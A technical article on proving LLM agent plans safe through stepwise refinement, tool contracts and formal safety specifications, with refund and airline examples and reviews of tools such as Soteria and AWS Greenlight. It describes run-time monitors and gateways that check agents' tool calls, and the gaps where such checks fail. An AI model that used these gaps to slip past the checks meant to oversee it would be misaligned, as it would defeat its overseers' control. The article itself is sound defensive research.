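# Certifying the safety of LLM agent plans by stepwise refinement

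## What refinement is and how it applies to an agent's plan

Stepwise refinement is a method of building software from a formal statement of what the software may do. The developer replaces that statement with a slightly more concrete one, proves that the new statement permits nothing the old one forbade, and repeats this until a machine can run the result. Computer scientists developed the method for programs that people write over weeks or months. An LLM agent produces a plan in seconds, for a single task, and then acts on it, so each plan would have to be proved safe by refinement before the agent's first action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies from a search in May 2026 and found no system that gave formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task.

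### Agents, tools, plans and traces

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that acts by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a database query, a payment or a shell command. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use the example of an airline agent that a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has verified that no flight on the reservation has already been flown. Suppose the agent writes this plan:

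1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute the hours since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise refuse and stop.

The plan describes the tool calls that the agent intends to make, with their order and conditions. A trace is the record of one execution: each call, its arguments and its result. If the time tool returns 26, the trace holds two calls and no cancellation; if it returns 5, a third call follows. One plan therefore stands for many traces, and a proof about the plan has to cover all of them. (Dantas and colleagues define a plan more narrowly, as a finite sequence of actions, which leaves no room for the "if" in step 3.)

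This plan is wrong because it never checks whether a flight has been flown, so every trace that ends in a cancellation breaks the policy. A trial run on a booking 26 hours old would not have revealed the error, because it would have ended in a correct refusal. Soteria, which combines proofs about plans with enforcement at run time, catches the omission by proof before the agent calls any tool.

### Conditions, invariants and two kinds of property

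To reason about a plan without running it, one needs a statement of what each call does. A precondition says what must hold before an action, and a postcondition says what the action then guarantees. The payment tool that He and colleagues describe requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation ID. Programmers write such a claim as a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare, who introduced the idea in 1969:

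{P} S {Q}

The triple {P} S {Q} means that if P holds when S starts, and S finishes, then Q holds at the end. If P is false at the start, Q may not hold at the end, even if S finishes. For a coding agent, P might be that an input file exists. This example comes from *StateMirror* (2026), which studies tool calls that rely on false assumptions about the workspace.

If the triples {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} hold, then so does {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}. A proof about a long plan can therefore be split into proofs about its steps, as long as each step establishes what the next one needs. For a system that can run for any number of steps, one instead uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds in every reachable state. Proving that the invariant holds at the start and that every action preserves it establishes it for traces of any length.

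Requirements on traces come in two main kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "The agent never cancels a reservation without first checking for flown flights." A finite trace is enough to show a violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "The customer eventually gets an answer." No finite trace can refute it, since the answer might still come. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the customer must get an answer within ten tool calls, a trace with ten calls and no answer shows a violation.

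### Refinement as inclusion of behaviours

One description refines another when the other already allowed everything the new one can do. The smallest example takes two lines:

- Abstract: return some whole number above 10. Possible behaviours: 11, 12, 13, …
- Concrete: return 12. Possible behaviours: 12.

"Return 12" refines "return some number above 10" because the set {12} lies inside the set {11, 12, 13, …}. "Return 9" is not a refinement, because 9 is outside that set. Anyone who relied only on getting a number above 10 can use "return 12" instead.

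For a system that acts over time, the behaviours are traces. Li and Smith, in *Refining autonomous agents with declarative beliefs and desires*, give the definition in this form: M₂ refines M₁ when

tr(M₂) ⊆ R(tr(M₁))

Here tr(M) is the set of all traces of M, and R is a relation that translates between the variables of the two descriptions. R is needed because the abstract description may refer to an "eligible reservation" where the concrete one has only a timestamp and a yes-or-no answer about flown flights. When an action's precondition does not hold, Li and Smith let the abstract system do anything, so any concrete behaviour is allowed. A refinement may therefore accept more inputs than the specification requires.

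In the airline case, the starting specification could be to leave the reservation unchanged, or to cancel it if the policy permits. A first step might split this into checking how old the booking is and whether any flight has been flown, then cancelling only if both answers allow it. A further step specifies which tools to call and in what order. No series of valid steps leads to the faulty plan above, because that plan has traces with a cancellation and no check, which the specification does not allow.

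A developer may narrow only what the agent controls. He can choose which number above 10 to return, but not what the time tool answers. Li and Smith state explicitly that the agent controls its own state and outputs, while the environment controls the inputs. A plan that covered only bookings less than a day old would have fewer traces, but customers with older bookings would still write in. A proof about a plan therefore has to cover every result that the tool's stated postcondition permits.

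Small refinement steps add up because inclusion is transitive. If C refines B and B refines A, then C refines A, so nobody has to compare the finished plan directly with the original specification. The method also needs monotonicity, which means that replacing one part of a program with a refinement of that part refines the whole. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026), which treats a compiler's successive translations as refinement steps, points out that the theory works only because the operators that build programs have this property.

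### Proof obligations and who discharges them

Nobody proves an inclusion by listing traces, since there are usually infinitely many. A tool generates a set of formulas instead, whose truth is enough to establish the claim, and each of these is a proof obligation. Abrial, Butler and colleagues (2009), in *Rodin*, a paper on a toolset for the modelling language Event-B, show one at work on a model of people entering and leaving a building. The model keeps two sets, *in* and *out*, with the invariant that no one belongs to both. In the first draft, the event "enter" takes a person *u* from outside and adds them to *in*. Rodin then asks for a proof of the following:

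given in ∩ out = ∅ and u ∈ out, show (in ∪ {u}) ∩ out = ∅

This is false because the draft doesn't remove the person from *out*, so *u* is now in both sets. Once the modeller adds this step, Rodin proves all ten of the model's obligations automatically.

Different kinds of program can do the proving. An automated solver searches for a proof by itself. Dafny, the verifier to which He and colleagues pass Soteria's obligations, works this way. Such tools are convenient but sometimes fail to prove a true formula, and Abrial and colleagues warn that an unproved obligation may reflect a weak prover and not a mistake in the model. With a proof assistant such as Coq or Isabelle, a person or another program supplies the proof and the assistant checks every inference. This extends what can be proved but takes considerable labour. A model checker explores every state of a finite model and returns a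 trace that violates the required property if it finds one. Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini (2008), in *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees*, point out that theorem provers cannot settle everything, because first-order logic is undecidable, and that model checking can become infeasible for very complex systems.

One can run any of these on a finished plan or use them while building it. Soteria checks finished plans. The language model writes a plan, and if it fails a check, the verifier returns a diagnosis so the model can repair it, up to a fixed number of attempts. In refinement, the developer proves each step as they take it. Mermet and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this: proving a program is much harder than proving a specification, and proving a finished program comes very late in the design. The second reason matters less for a language model, which can replace a rejected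 plan quickly. The first still applies, because a finished plan comes without the intermediate conditions that explain why it works. The verifier or the user has to reconstruct them, whereas a plan built by refinement already includes them.

### From structured programming to Event-B

In *The Paradigms of Programming* (reprinted in 2005), Robert Floyd described stepwise refinement, or top-down design, as breaking a problem into a very small number of simpler ones. He treated it as the first phase of structured programming, which he credited to Edsger Dijkstra, Niklaus Wirth and David Parnas, among others. The name comes from the title of Wirth's 1971 paper, *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement*. Wirth saw programming as a sequence of design decisions about how to split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures.

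Dijkstra's 1975 paper on guarded commands added a formal approach, in which the programmer derives the program from the condition it has to establish. Ralph-Johan Back and Carroll Morgan then developed the refinement calculus, a set of laws for moving from specification to code. Morgan's "specification statement" of 1988 lets an unimplemented requirement stand inside a program as if it were a command, so one can prove theorems about a half-finished program. Researchers still build on Dijkstra's and Morgan's papers. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) cites both and applies stepwise refinement to hardware descriptions.

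Jean-Raymond Abrial's B Method brought refinement into large industrial projects. Event-B, which grew out of the B Method and Back's Action Systems, extended refinement from software to whole systems, including mechanical parts and the system's environment. This makes Event-B attractive for agents, because the database and the payment service lie outside the plan but determine what the plan does.

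### Earlier attempts to refine agents and plans

In Mermet and colleagues' Goal Decomposition Trees, an agent's main goal is the root, and operators for sequence, choice and iteration split it into subgoals. For an agent that must reach a location on a grid, the root repeats a "move" goal, which splits into horizontal and vertical cases that each shorten the distance. The method takes its proof obligations from the B Method and generates them separately for each part of the tree, so changing one node does not require proving everything else again. Each action that can fail has a statement of what holds after failure. For example, a robot that fails to open a door has learned that the door is locked. A designer can also verify a subtree once and reuse it like a single action, much as Soteria now reuses verified sub-plans.

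Li and Smith worked with belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions according to what they take to be true and what they are trying to achieve. They modelled these agents in an extension of Object-Z, a formal specification language, and represented desires as a prioritised list of goals in temporal logic. Adding a goal refines an agent because it removes traces. But if one agent already refines another, adding the same goal to both can break that refinement. For example, an agent might have two traces that share a beginning, *s*, which reaches the goal, and *t*, which does not. Deleting *s* refines the agent. When both versions are given the goal, the original drops *t* because it could have followed *s*. The refined agent can no longer reach the goal, so the definition allows it to follow *t*, which the original would not do. Li and Smith prevented this by also requiring that the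 refined agent not lose any chance of reaching the goal that the original had. The same failure can occur with a safety rule that an agent pursues only while it can, but not with a rule that directly excludes traces.

In *A Formal Approach Combining Event-B and PDDL for Planning Problems* (2021), Ammar and Bhiri develop a description of a planning problem by refinement in Event-B, then translate it into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description gives the available actions, a starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. For the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals crossing a river, they begin with a single "cross" event that may change the numbers on the banks arbitrarily. They refine it into ten specific crossings with conditions that keep the missionaries from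 being outnumbered. Their proofs cover this description of the domain. An ordinary planner then finds the plan, and a separate validator can check whether the plan follows from the description.

### An untrusted generator and a trusted checker

In all three approaches, people wrote the design and could be asked why it was right. A language model's explanation of its own plan is weaker evidence, since the same process produced both. Refinement is still plausible here because a proof's validity does not depend on who found it. An untrusted generator proposes a plan, a refinement step or a whole proof, and a small trusted checker determines whether it is valid. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agentic AI, recommends this division, in which the part that executes actions is deterministic and verifiable and the language model remains an "untrusted proposer".

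Separating proposing from checking helps because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Ammar and Bhiri cite a planner that solved an eight-tile sliding puzzle in 52 moves. Finding those moves requires searching a very large number of positions, but confirming them takes only 52 look-ups. An agent's plan is harder to check because it has branches and the tools' answers are unknown in advance, but the same principle applies. *Event-B Agent* (2026) uses a language model to plan the refinement steps and propose the gluing invariants, which are the conditions that link concrete variables to abstract ones. It relies on proof obligations to establish that each step is correct. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) claims the first use of refinement calculus to verify agents' actions at run time. If the checker is sound, a bad proposal wastes time and may cause the task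 to fail, but it does not produce a false proof.

This arrangement moves trust to the checker, the program that turns a plan into obligations, and the specification and tool descriptions that those obligations mention. The size of the trusted part depends on the tools. The core of a proof assistant can be small enough for experts to study closely, whereas an automated verifier with its solver is a large piece of software.

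The product of a successful check is a certificate: the discharged obligations for one plan, together with the assumptions they rest on. What it asserts is a conditional:

if the assumptions hold, every execution of this plan meets this specification.

For a corrected version of the airline plan, the assumptions would include that the flown-flight tool returns correct answers, that the cancellation tool cancels only the reservation it receives, and that nothing relevant changes between the check and the cancellation. An execution "of this plan" must also follow the plan. In Soteria, a language model carries out the plan and may depart from it, so He and colleagues place a run-time monitor in front of every tool call. The monitor also checks each result against the tool's postcondition. If a result violates the postcondition, Soteria aborts the execution because an assumption of the proof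 is false.

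## Writing the safety specification

A certificate is only as reliable as the specification behind it. If the specification omits a rule, a plan that breaks the rule can still pass every proof. If the specification is too strict, the checker rejects harmless plans. A prover cannot find either fault by itself, because the specification has to match what a person or company meant. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), an Amazon Web Services (AWS) paper on translating English into logic, accepts that no method can prove that a formula means the same as an English sentence.

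### Standing policy and single requests

A company's standing policy applies to every task in a domain. Oracle's conceptual design for checking agents' plans gives examples from cloud computing: nobody may delete production resources without an approved change request, and certain irreversible operations need a person's approval. The intent of a request applies only to that request. A customer with two damaged deliveries might write, "Please refund the lamp. I'll keep the table." The policy would permit both refunds, but the customer wants only one.

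People can validate a standing policy because they write it once and use it thousands of times, which justifies a slow review. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a service that translates a company's document into logical rules and a schema of variables and types. The service also gives reviewers references to the original document, so they can compare each rule with text they already know (AWS, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026).

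A request gets no such review. Something has to formalise it in seconds, and only the customer, who usually can't read logic, knows whether the result is right. A paraphrase in plain English helps a little, but a language model would write that too. There are also too many formulas for staff to check. Bice, who spoke for AWS in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends, gave the example of an airline agent that makes 100,000 booking changes a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers.

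The request should be able to narrow the policy but never widen it. Let P be the set of traces that the policy allows and I the set that the formalised request allows. The checker proves that every trace of the plan lies in P ∩ I. If the model gets I wrong, the agent may refund the table instead of the lamp, but the checker will still reject any plan with a trace outside P. The policy should therefore include every rule whose violation would be serious.

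### Four forms of rule

Writing safety rules in a logic requires first defining their vocabulary. In Oracle's design, a sentence about deleting production resources must first map to defined concepts for the delete operation, the production environment and the approval status. For a shop's refund agent, the vocabulary might contain orders *o*, amounts *a*, and the calls refund(*o*, *a*) and approve(*o*, *a*). The table gives one rule of each common form.

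| Form | Formula, for every order *o* and amount *a* | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| State invariant | refunded(o) ≤ paid(o) | The shop has never refunded more on an order than the customer paid. |
| Ordering of calls | call(j) = refund(o, a) ∧ a > 50 ⇒ ∃i < j · call(i) = approve(o, a) | An approval for the same order and amount comes before every refund above 50. |
| Data-flow rule | call(j) = refund(o, a) ⇒ sources(account(j)) ⊆ {payment record} | The account that receives the money comes from the payment record and from nowhere else, such as the customer's message. |
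| Temporal-logic formula | G(flag(o) ⇒ (¬refund(o) W clear(o))) | After a fraud warning on an order, the agent refunds nothing on it until someone clears the warning. |

In the last formula, G means "at every point in the trace" and W means "until, if ever". If nobody clears the warning, the agent never pays. The stronger operator U, "until", would also require that somebody eventually clears the warning, which is a liveness property the agent cannot guarantee.

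Invariants are the easiest of the four to prove, because each action can be checked separately. But an invariant describes one state at a time, so it can refer to the past only if the state records it. Ordering rules are closer to the way people write policies, but they are easy to get slightly wrong. The one in the table lets a single approval of 80 cover ten refunds of 80, because the approval comes before all ten. A data-flow rule needs every value to have a label listing its sources. If a language model reads both the payment record and the customer's message and then writes an account number, the only safe label lists both sources, so the rule forbids the refund.

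Temporal logic can express ordering rules and much else in one language, but it is somewhat harder for the policy's owner to read. Dantas and colleagues define plan safety in temporal logic over finite traces. They call any such formula a safety property, so their term also includes "the customer eventually gets an answer", which is usually called a liveness property.

Refinement is easier if the state records everything the rules depend on. If the state includes a set of unused approvals, the ordering rule becomes a condition on that set at the moment of the refund. The fraud rule needs one yes-or-no variable per order.

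### A refund agent

An online shop's agent gives refunds under the following policy:

- Total refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid.
- A refund above 50 needs earlier approval.
- The agent gives refunds only for damaged goods.

Amounts are whole numbers in a single currency, and each order holds one item. The abstract state has four parts:

- paid(o) is what the customer paid for order *o*, and it never changes.
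- refunded(o) is the total refunded on *o* so far, and it starts at 0.
- approved is the set of pairs (*o*, *a*) for which a person has approved a refund of *a* on *o* that the agent has not yet made. It starts empty.
- damaged is the set of orders whose goods are damaged.

Written in the style of Event-B, the one event that pays out money is:

```
Refund(o, a)
  when  a > 0
        refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o)
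        a > 50 ⇒ (o, a) ∈ approved
        o ∈ damaged
  then  refunded(o) := refunded(o) + a
        approved := approved \ {(o, a)}
```

A second event, Approve(o, a), adds a pair to *approved*, and only a person can trigger it. Refund removes the pair, so each approval allows at most one refund.

The conditions after "when" are guards, so the event cannot happen while any of them is false. A rule that forbids something has to be a guard rather than a precondition in Li and Smith's sense, because a false precondition here would leave the agent free to do anything about an undamaged lamp.

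The limit on total refunds appears twice, as a guard and as the invariant refunded(o) ≤ paid(o). The two together produce a proof obligation:

given refunded(o) ≤ paid(o) and refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o), show refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o)

The proof is immediate, but it would have failed if the author had forgotten the guard, exposing the mistake. If the author had instead typed 500 rather than 50 in the approval rule, every obligation could still be proved, because nothing else in the model mentions the limit. To guard against this, the author can state the rule a second time in another form. This means adding a log of all refunds and approvals, and an invariant that each logged refund above 50 has its own approval. A wrong number in one place then makes a proof fail.

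The set *damaged* represents a fact about the world that the agent can't see, since it has only the customer's word and perhaps a photograph. Any plan that refines this event will need a tool or a model whose answer is used in place of that fact. The specification also doesn't guarantee the customer anything, so an agent that refuses every refund satisfies it.

### How often language models translate a rule wrongly

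Few companies employ people who can write such an event, so a language model is the obvious translator. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from English into PDDL, the planning language, had the right meaning. This is weak evidence about safety rules, because a PDDL description covers a whole planning problem and so leaves much more room for error than a single rule. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

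Other published figures vary widely. Acar and Goldweber cite work from 2023 in which fine-tuned models translated English into temporal logic with more than 95% accuracy. They also cite a test from the same year in which GPT-4 resolved ambiguous sentences correctly 32% of the time, compared with 90% for human-written answers. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap between the models' scores suggests that deciding what a sentence means is harder than writing the logic.

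Acar and Goldweber's own experiment is the most relevant to a safety specification. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write several candidate formulas for each of 64 established rules for configuring AWS resources. To find out what each rule allowed, they deployed configurations that obeyed it and others that broke it. For 44 of the rules, all the candidates were logically equivalent. For 5 of the other 20, the most common answer was unsafe, meaning that it admitted a violation. Choosing the most common answer therefore gave an unsafe formula for at least 5 of the 64 rules, or about 8%.

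Their remedy is to sort the candidates by strength before choosing among them. Suppose a model offers two readings of the shop's approval rule:

- A: the agent needs approval if the refund would bring the order's total above 50.
- B: the agent needs approval if this one refund is above 50.

Reading A is stronger, since every trace that obeys A also obeys B, and a solver can establish this without looking at the English. The extra cases that B admits are those in B ∧ ¬A, such as two unapproved refunds of 30. The method puts only these cases to a language model and asks whether they still comply with the English rule. In general, let u be a stronger candidate and v a weaker one, s the intended meaning, and ctx the background facts. If u is already known to guarantee s, then

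v ∧ ctx ⊨ s exactly when (v ∧ ¬u) ∧ ctx ⊨ s

where ⊨ means "guarantees". This holds because v covers the cases in u together with those in v ∧ ¬u, and nothing else. The search begins with the strongest candidates and weakens them as long as the model answers yes. A mistaken "no" leaves a rule that is stricter than necessary, and only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through.

On the 20 disputed rules, this search never chose an unsafe formula. When Acar and Goldweber asked the same model about each candidate separately, without the ordering, it chose an unsafe formula for 5 rules and rejected every candidate for another 6. The narrower question evidently helps. The guarantee still depends on the model's "yes" answers. A solver rechecked 30 of them and confirmed 22, refuted 1 and could not decide 7.

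Acar and Goldweber ran the method on 152 further statements and count it as safe on at least 149, or 98.0%. That count is generous because it includes 10 cases in which none of the candidates was strong enough to be safe. The software treats its strongest candidates as adequate, so it did not detect these cases. Acar and Goldweber found them by hand and scored them as abstentions. Without this manual check, the software would have returned a formula that was too weak in 13 of the 152 cases, or about 9%. The true number may be higher, because they inspected only the cases flagged by the same language model that had written the formulas.

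### Catching a wrong specification

Since translation goes wrong this often, somebody has to test the specification before using it to judge plans. Some of the most useful tests don't require knowing what the author meant.

One check is to look for rules that hold vacuously. "Every refund above 50 has an approval" is true of any trace with no large refunds in it. This is harmless if large refunds can happen, but if the translator wrote the rule for refunds of type "large" and no tool ever sets that type, the rule holds in every trace and restricts nothing. To catch this, one asks the solver for a permitted trace in which the rule's condition is true, here one with an approved refund above 50. If no such trace exists, either the rule has no effect or the specification forbids too much.

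Acar and Goldweber found a real case in a published AWS rule that requires logging on "all methods" of a certain kind of gateway. AWS treats a gateway with no methods configured as a violation, but only three of ten candidate formulas rejected one. Four of the seven that accepted it were logically equivalent, requiring logging only if the gateway had any methods, so a vote for the most common formula would have picked the wrong reading.

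A solver can also find contradictory rules unaided. Suppose one department tells the agent to refund only damaged goods, while another promises 10 back on every late delivery. No action satisfies both rules when an undamaged lamp arrives late. If the contradiction is among the requirements, someone soon notices, because no plan for such an order can pass. But if the assumptions, such as the tool descriptions, contradict each other, every plan passes, because anything follows from a contradiction. Checking the assumptions separately for consistency is therefore worthwhile, even when all the proofs succeed.

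A specification can be consistent and still be wrong, and the cheapest way to find out is to feed it plans that ought to fail. For the refund agent these might include:

- a refund of 80 with no approval
- two approved refunds of 60 on an order that cost 100
- two refunds of 80 on the strength of one approval
- a refund for a lamp that arrived late but intact

If the checker accepts any of the four bad plans, the specification is too permissive. The test set also needs good plans that should pass, because a specification that forbids everything would reject all four bad ones. AWS has a similar step in its service for checking a model's answers against a policy. Customers write tests in plain English and the software uses them to improve the policy, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

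Tests like these cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. A solver can find others by comparing two candidate formulas and producing a case on which they disagree. Such a case is also the best thing to show the policy's owner, who may be unable to read B ∧ ¬A but can answer the question "May the agent make two refunds of 30 on the same order without asking anyone?" Acar and Goldweber compute a formula for all the cases that their candidates leave open, which they call the ambiguity residue, and suggest using it to write such questions. In the refund example, the shop's owner accepts split refunds, so reading B is correct and the guard stays as it is.

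The comparison needs a second translation, ideally by someone who hasn't seen the first. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong or the sentence is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence if both translations come from one model, which can misread a sentence the same way every time. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge this weakness in their set-up, where Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, answered the questions about them and helped to audit the results. A different model, or a person, would be a better second translator.

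### What AWS Greenlight and Google's verifier prove

Companies have begun to sell or give away tools for parts of this process. Google's verifier works on policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions that a program evaluates on each incoming request. The verifier translates a policy into logic and uses the Z3 solver to answer questions about all possible inputs. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents it as a safeguard for policies that AI agents write or revise.

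A user can ask whether two versions of a policy are equivalent. In Google's example, an agent tidies up a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production but drops a pair of brackets, and the verifier finds that the new version also allows port 443 outside production. A user can also check whether a condition always holds. If an engineer assumes that every port is either above 1024 or at most 80, the verifier returns the counterexample 81. For whole policies, the user writes assumptions and an assertion, and the verifier tries to prove that the assertion follows from the assumptions. One sample policy was supposed to refuse unapproved requests unless an administrator made them. The verifier found a request that violated this, because an earlier condition allowed privileged production workloads without requiring approval.

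Google says that every violation the tool reports is real and reproducible. If a possible problem depends on a custom function that the tool can't interpret, the tool returns "Inconclusive". A "Verified" result may not cover deeply nested data, since users can limit how deeply the tool examines it to save time. The larger gap is that users write the assertions, and nothing prompts them to add one they forgot. The results also apply only to the policy, not to any plan that an agent makes under it.

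AWS Greenlight, introduced in preview at AWS's re:Invent conference in 2026, covers more of the process. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before anyone approves a change, the service shows which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. Once people approve the rules, a gateway or sandbox outside the agent checks every call and stops any that break the rules.

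According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is reasonable if all the agent's calls go through the gateway and the gateway works. But Garman is wrong about misinterpretation, because it can happen when the language model turns English into a rule, before any proof begins. AWS's own researchers measured this kind of error. Bice was more careful, telling Computertrends in an interview that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that a customer has specified and modelled.

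That leaves much of the work to the customer. LoanLogics, a mortgage-auditing firm that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. The service can flag conflicts between policies, but Bice said that people must decide which policy to follow. He declined to estimate how long it takes a company to turn its policies into rules. Rules that a model infers from old logs need particular care, because the logs record what an agent did, which may not be what it should have done.

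A rule can also match the customer's wording exactly and still be too narrow. An earlier AWS product, Policy in AgentCore, turns plain-English limits into rules that a gateway enforces, and Amazon illustrates it with an instruction to block any refund above $1,000. That rule allows two refunds of $600 on an order worth $700. To block the second, the gateway needs a record of what the agent has already refunded. A CEL policy needs that record too, because it can use only the inputs of the current request. A proof that the policy blocks every excessive refund holds only if some tool supplies the correct running total.

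## Describing the tools and choosing a form for the plan

Refinement ends once the specification has been turned into tool calls. A proof treats each call as a black box with a tool contract, which states what must hold before the call and what holds after it. If a contract is wrong, a plan can be unsafe even though its proof is valid. A program must also be able to generate proof obligations from the plan, so the plan can't be written as a paragraph of English.

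### What a tool contract contains

The shop's refund agent pays customers through a tool, send_refund(*o*, *a*), which asks a payment service to return the amount *a* on order *o*. A full contract could look like this, where "old" marks a value from before the call:

```
send_refund(o, a)
  requires      a > 0
                refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o)
                the agent has locked o
  if ok         refunded(o) = old refunded(o) + a
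  if declined   refunded(o) = old refunded(o)
  if timed out  either of the two results above
  changes       refunded(o), and nothing else
  meanwhile     staff may add approvals, and may refund
                any order that the agent has not locked
```

The "requires" lines are the precondition, and *StateMirror* classifies a call as hallucinated if any of them is false at the time of the call. The precondition omits the policy's rules on approval and damage because the payment service doesn't enforce them; it would refund an undamaged lamp. The plan has to establish those conditions itself.

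No precondition can list everything a call needs to succeed, since the bank may be offline or the customer's card closed. This is the qualification problem, which *On Action Theory Change* (2014) traces to a 1977 paper by John McCarthy. In practice, the solution is to list the ways the call can fail and the state each failure produces. A timeout is harder to handle than other failures because the money may or may not have moved. A plan that retries immediately could pay twice, so it has to look up the total first.

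The "changes" line is the frame condition, which limits what the call itself can alter. The "meanwhile" line covers what other people can alter during the task. A fact that held before the call is guaranteed to hold afterwards only if neither line allows it to change. Without the lock, a staff member could refund the same order by hand after the agent read the total but before it paid.

### A proof with the frame condition missing

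Suppose a customer has two damaged items, one on order A and one on order B. Each cost 50, the shop has refunded nothing so far, and the agent has locked both orders. The plan refunds 30 on A and, if that succeeds, 40 on B. This is within the limit, but to prove it, the checker must show that the precondition of the second call holds after the first.

If the contract has no "changes" line, all that the checker learns from the first call is the new total on A:

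given refunded(A) = 30, show refunded(B) + 40 ≤ paid(B)

The solver rejects this with a counterexample in which refunded(B) is 50, because the contract doesn't rule out the refund on A also refunding B in full. With the frame condition, refunded(B) = 0 and paid(B) = 50 still hold, so the obligation becomes 40 ≤ 50.

Rejecting a good plan is harmless, but a checker that assumes a tool changes only what its postcondition mentions can accept an unsafe plan. Suppose A and B travelled in one parcel, and the payment service returns the delivery charge of 15 with the first refund, recording it against B. After the first call, refunded(B) is 15. The second call raises it to 55, which is 5 more than the customer paid for B, even though every step of the proof was valid. A correct frame condition would list the totals of both orders, and the checker would then have rejected the plan.

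John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* properties, one may need *mn* such assumptions. *AutoFrame* (Rivera and Meyer, 2018) describes the usual remedy, which is to list what an operation may change and treat everything else as fixed. Dafny, the verifier that Soteria uses, has a "modifies" clause for this list, which is short but has to be written correctly.

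### Where contracts come from

The easiest source for describing a tool is its documentation. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server lists each tool's name, input format and English description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. Of these tools, 11.3% had no description and another 9.93% had one that contradicted the code. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, the kind of omission that caused the overpayment above.

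Shi and colleagues used a language model to find the mismatches, then checked 400 of its verdicts by hand. It had wrongly flagged 8 of 200 tools and wrongly passed 5 of 200. If those rates hold for the whole set, the true number of mismatches is closer to 2,200 than to the 1,907 they report. Descriptions can also be incomplete without being false. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that 3,093 of 10,831 servers lack descriptions of return values.

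Code is a better source where it is available. Rivera and Meyer's tool works out frame conditions from a program's text, and in about 25 seconds it reproduced all 169 that people had written by hand for an 8,000-line library. The hard part is aliasing, where two names refer to the same object, so a change made through one name also affects the other. An agent faces the same problem when two file paths lead to the same file. The analysis also needs the whole program, which a shop rarely has for another company's payment service. A contract taken from code can no longer be relied on once the provider releases a new version.

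Testing needs no source code. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) derives contracts for shell commands by running them in a sandbox with many combinations of options and file-system states, and recording what happens to the files. For rm, which deletes files, this meant 8,749,056 configurations. The contracts were correct for 59 of 60 commands. But a finite set of runs can miss a case, and these runs never varied the environment variables, which can also alter a command's behaviour. Nobody can run a payment tool millions of times on live accounts, and the provider's test version may behave differently.

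The last source is a language model's guess. In *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), models inferred contracts for 100 invented tools. The best result, from Claude Opus 4.8 with both documentation and records of past calls, matched the correct contract exactly for 77% of the tools. Agents that used these contracts to decide which tool to offer next completed 98% of their tasks, against 99% with the correct contracts. That is good enough for choosing tools, where a missing effect at worst hides a useful tool, but in a proof a missing effect can make a false claim provable. The paper's contracts also have no field for frame conditions, failure results or interference, and the recorded calls were mainly successful ones. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports that models have a related bias toward simple postconditions that constrain only the output. For send_refund, such a postcondition might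 be "returns a confirmation ID", which is true but doesn't help prove the limit on refunds.

Checking the contract on every call catches some of these errors. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a symbolic record of the world, checks each tool's precondition against it, and checks the result against the postcondition. If the result fails, ToolGate discards it and leaves the record unchanged. This works well for a look-up. But if send_refund moves the money and returns a garbled confirmation, the record still shows no refund, and the agent may pay again. Checking the result also can't detect side effects that are missing from the result.

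### Shells, browsers and code interpreters

A shell tool or code interpreter accepts a string and runs it as a program. Its precondition excludes almost nothing, and the only postcondition that holds for every string is that the computer ends in some state the agent's permissions allow. The frame condition is just as weak, because the call may change anything within those permissions. In a browser, the effect of a click depends on a page that somebody else wrote and can change at any time.

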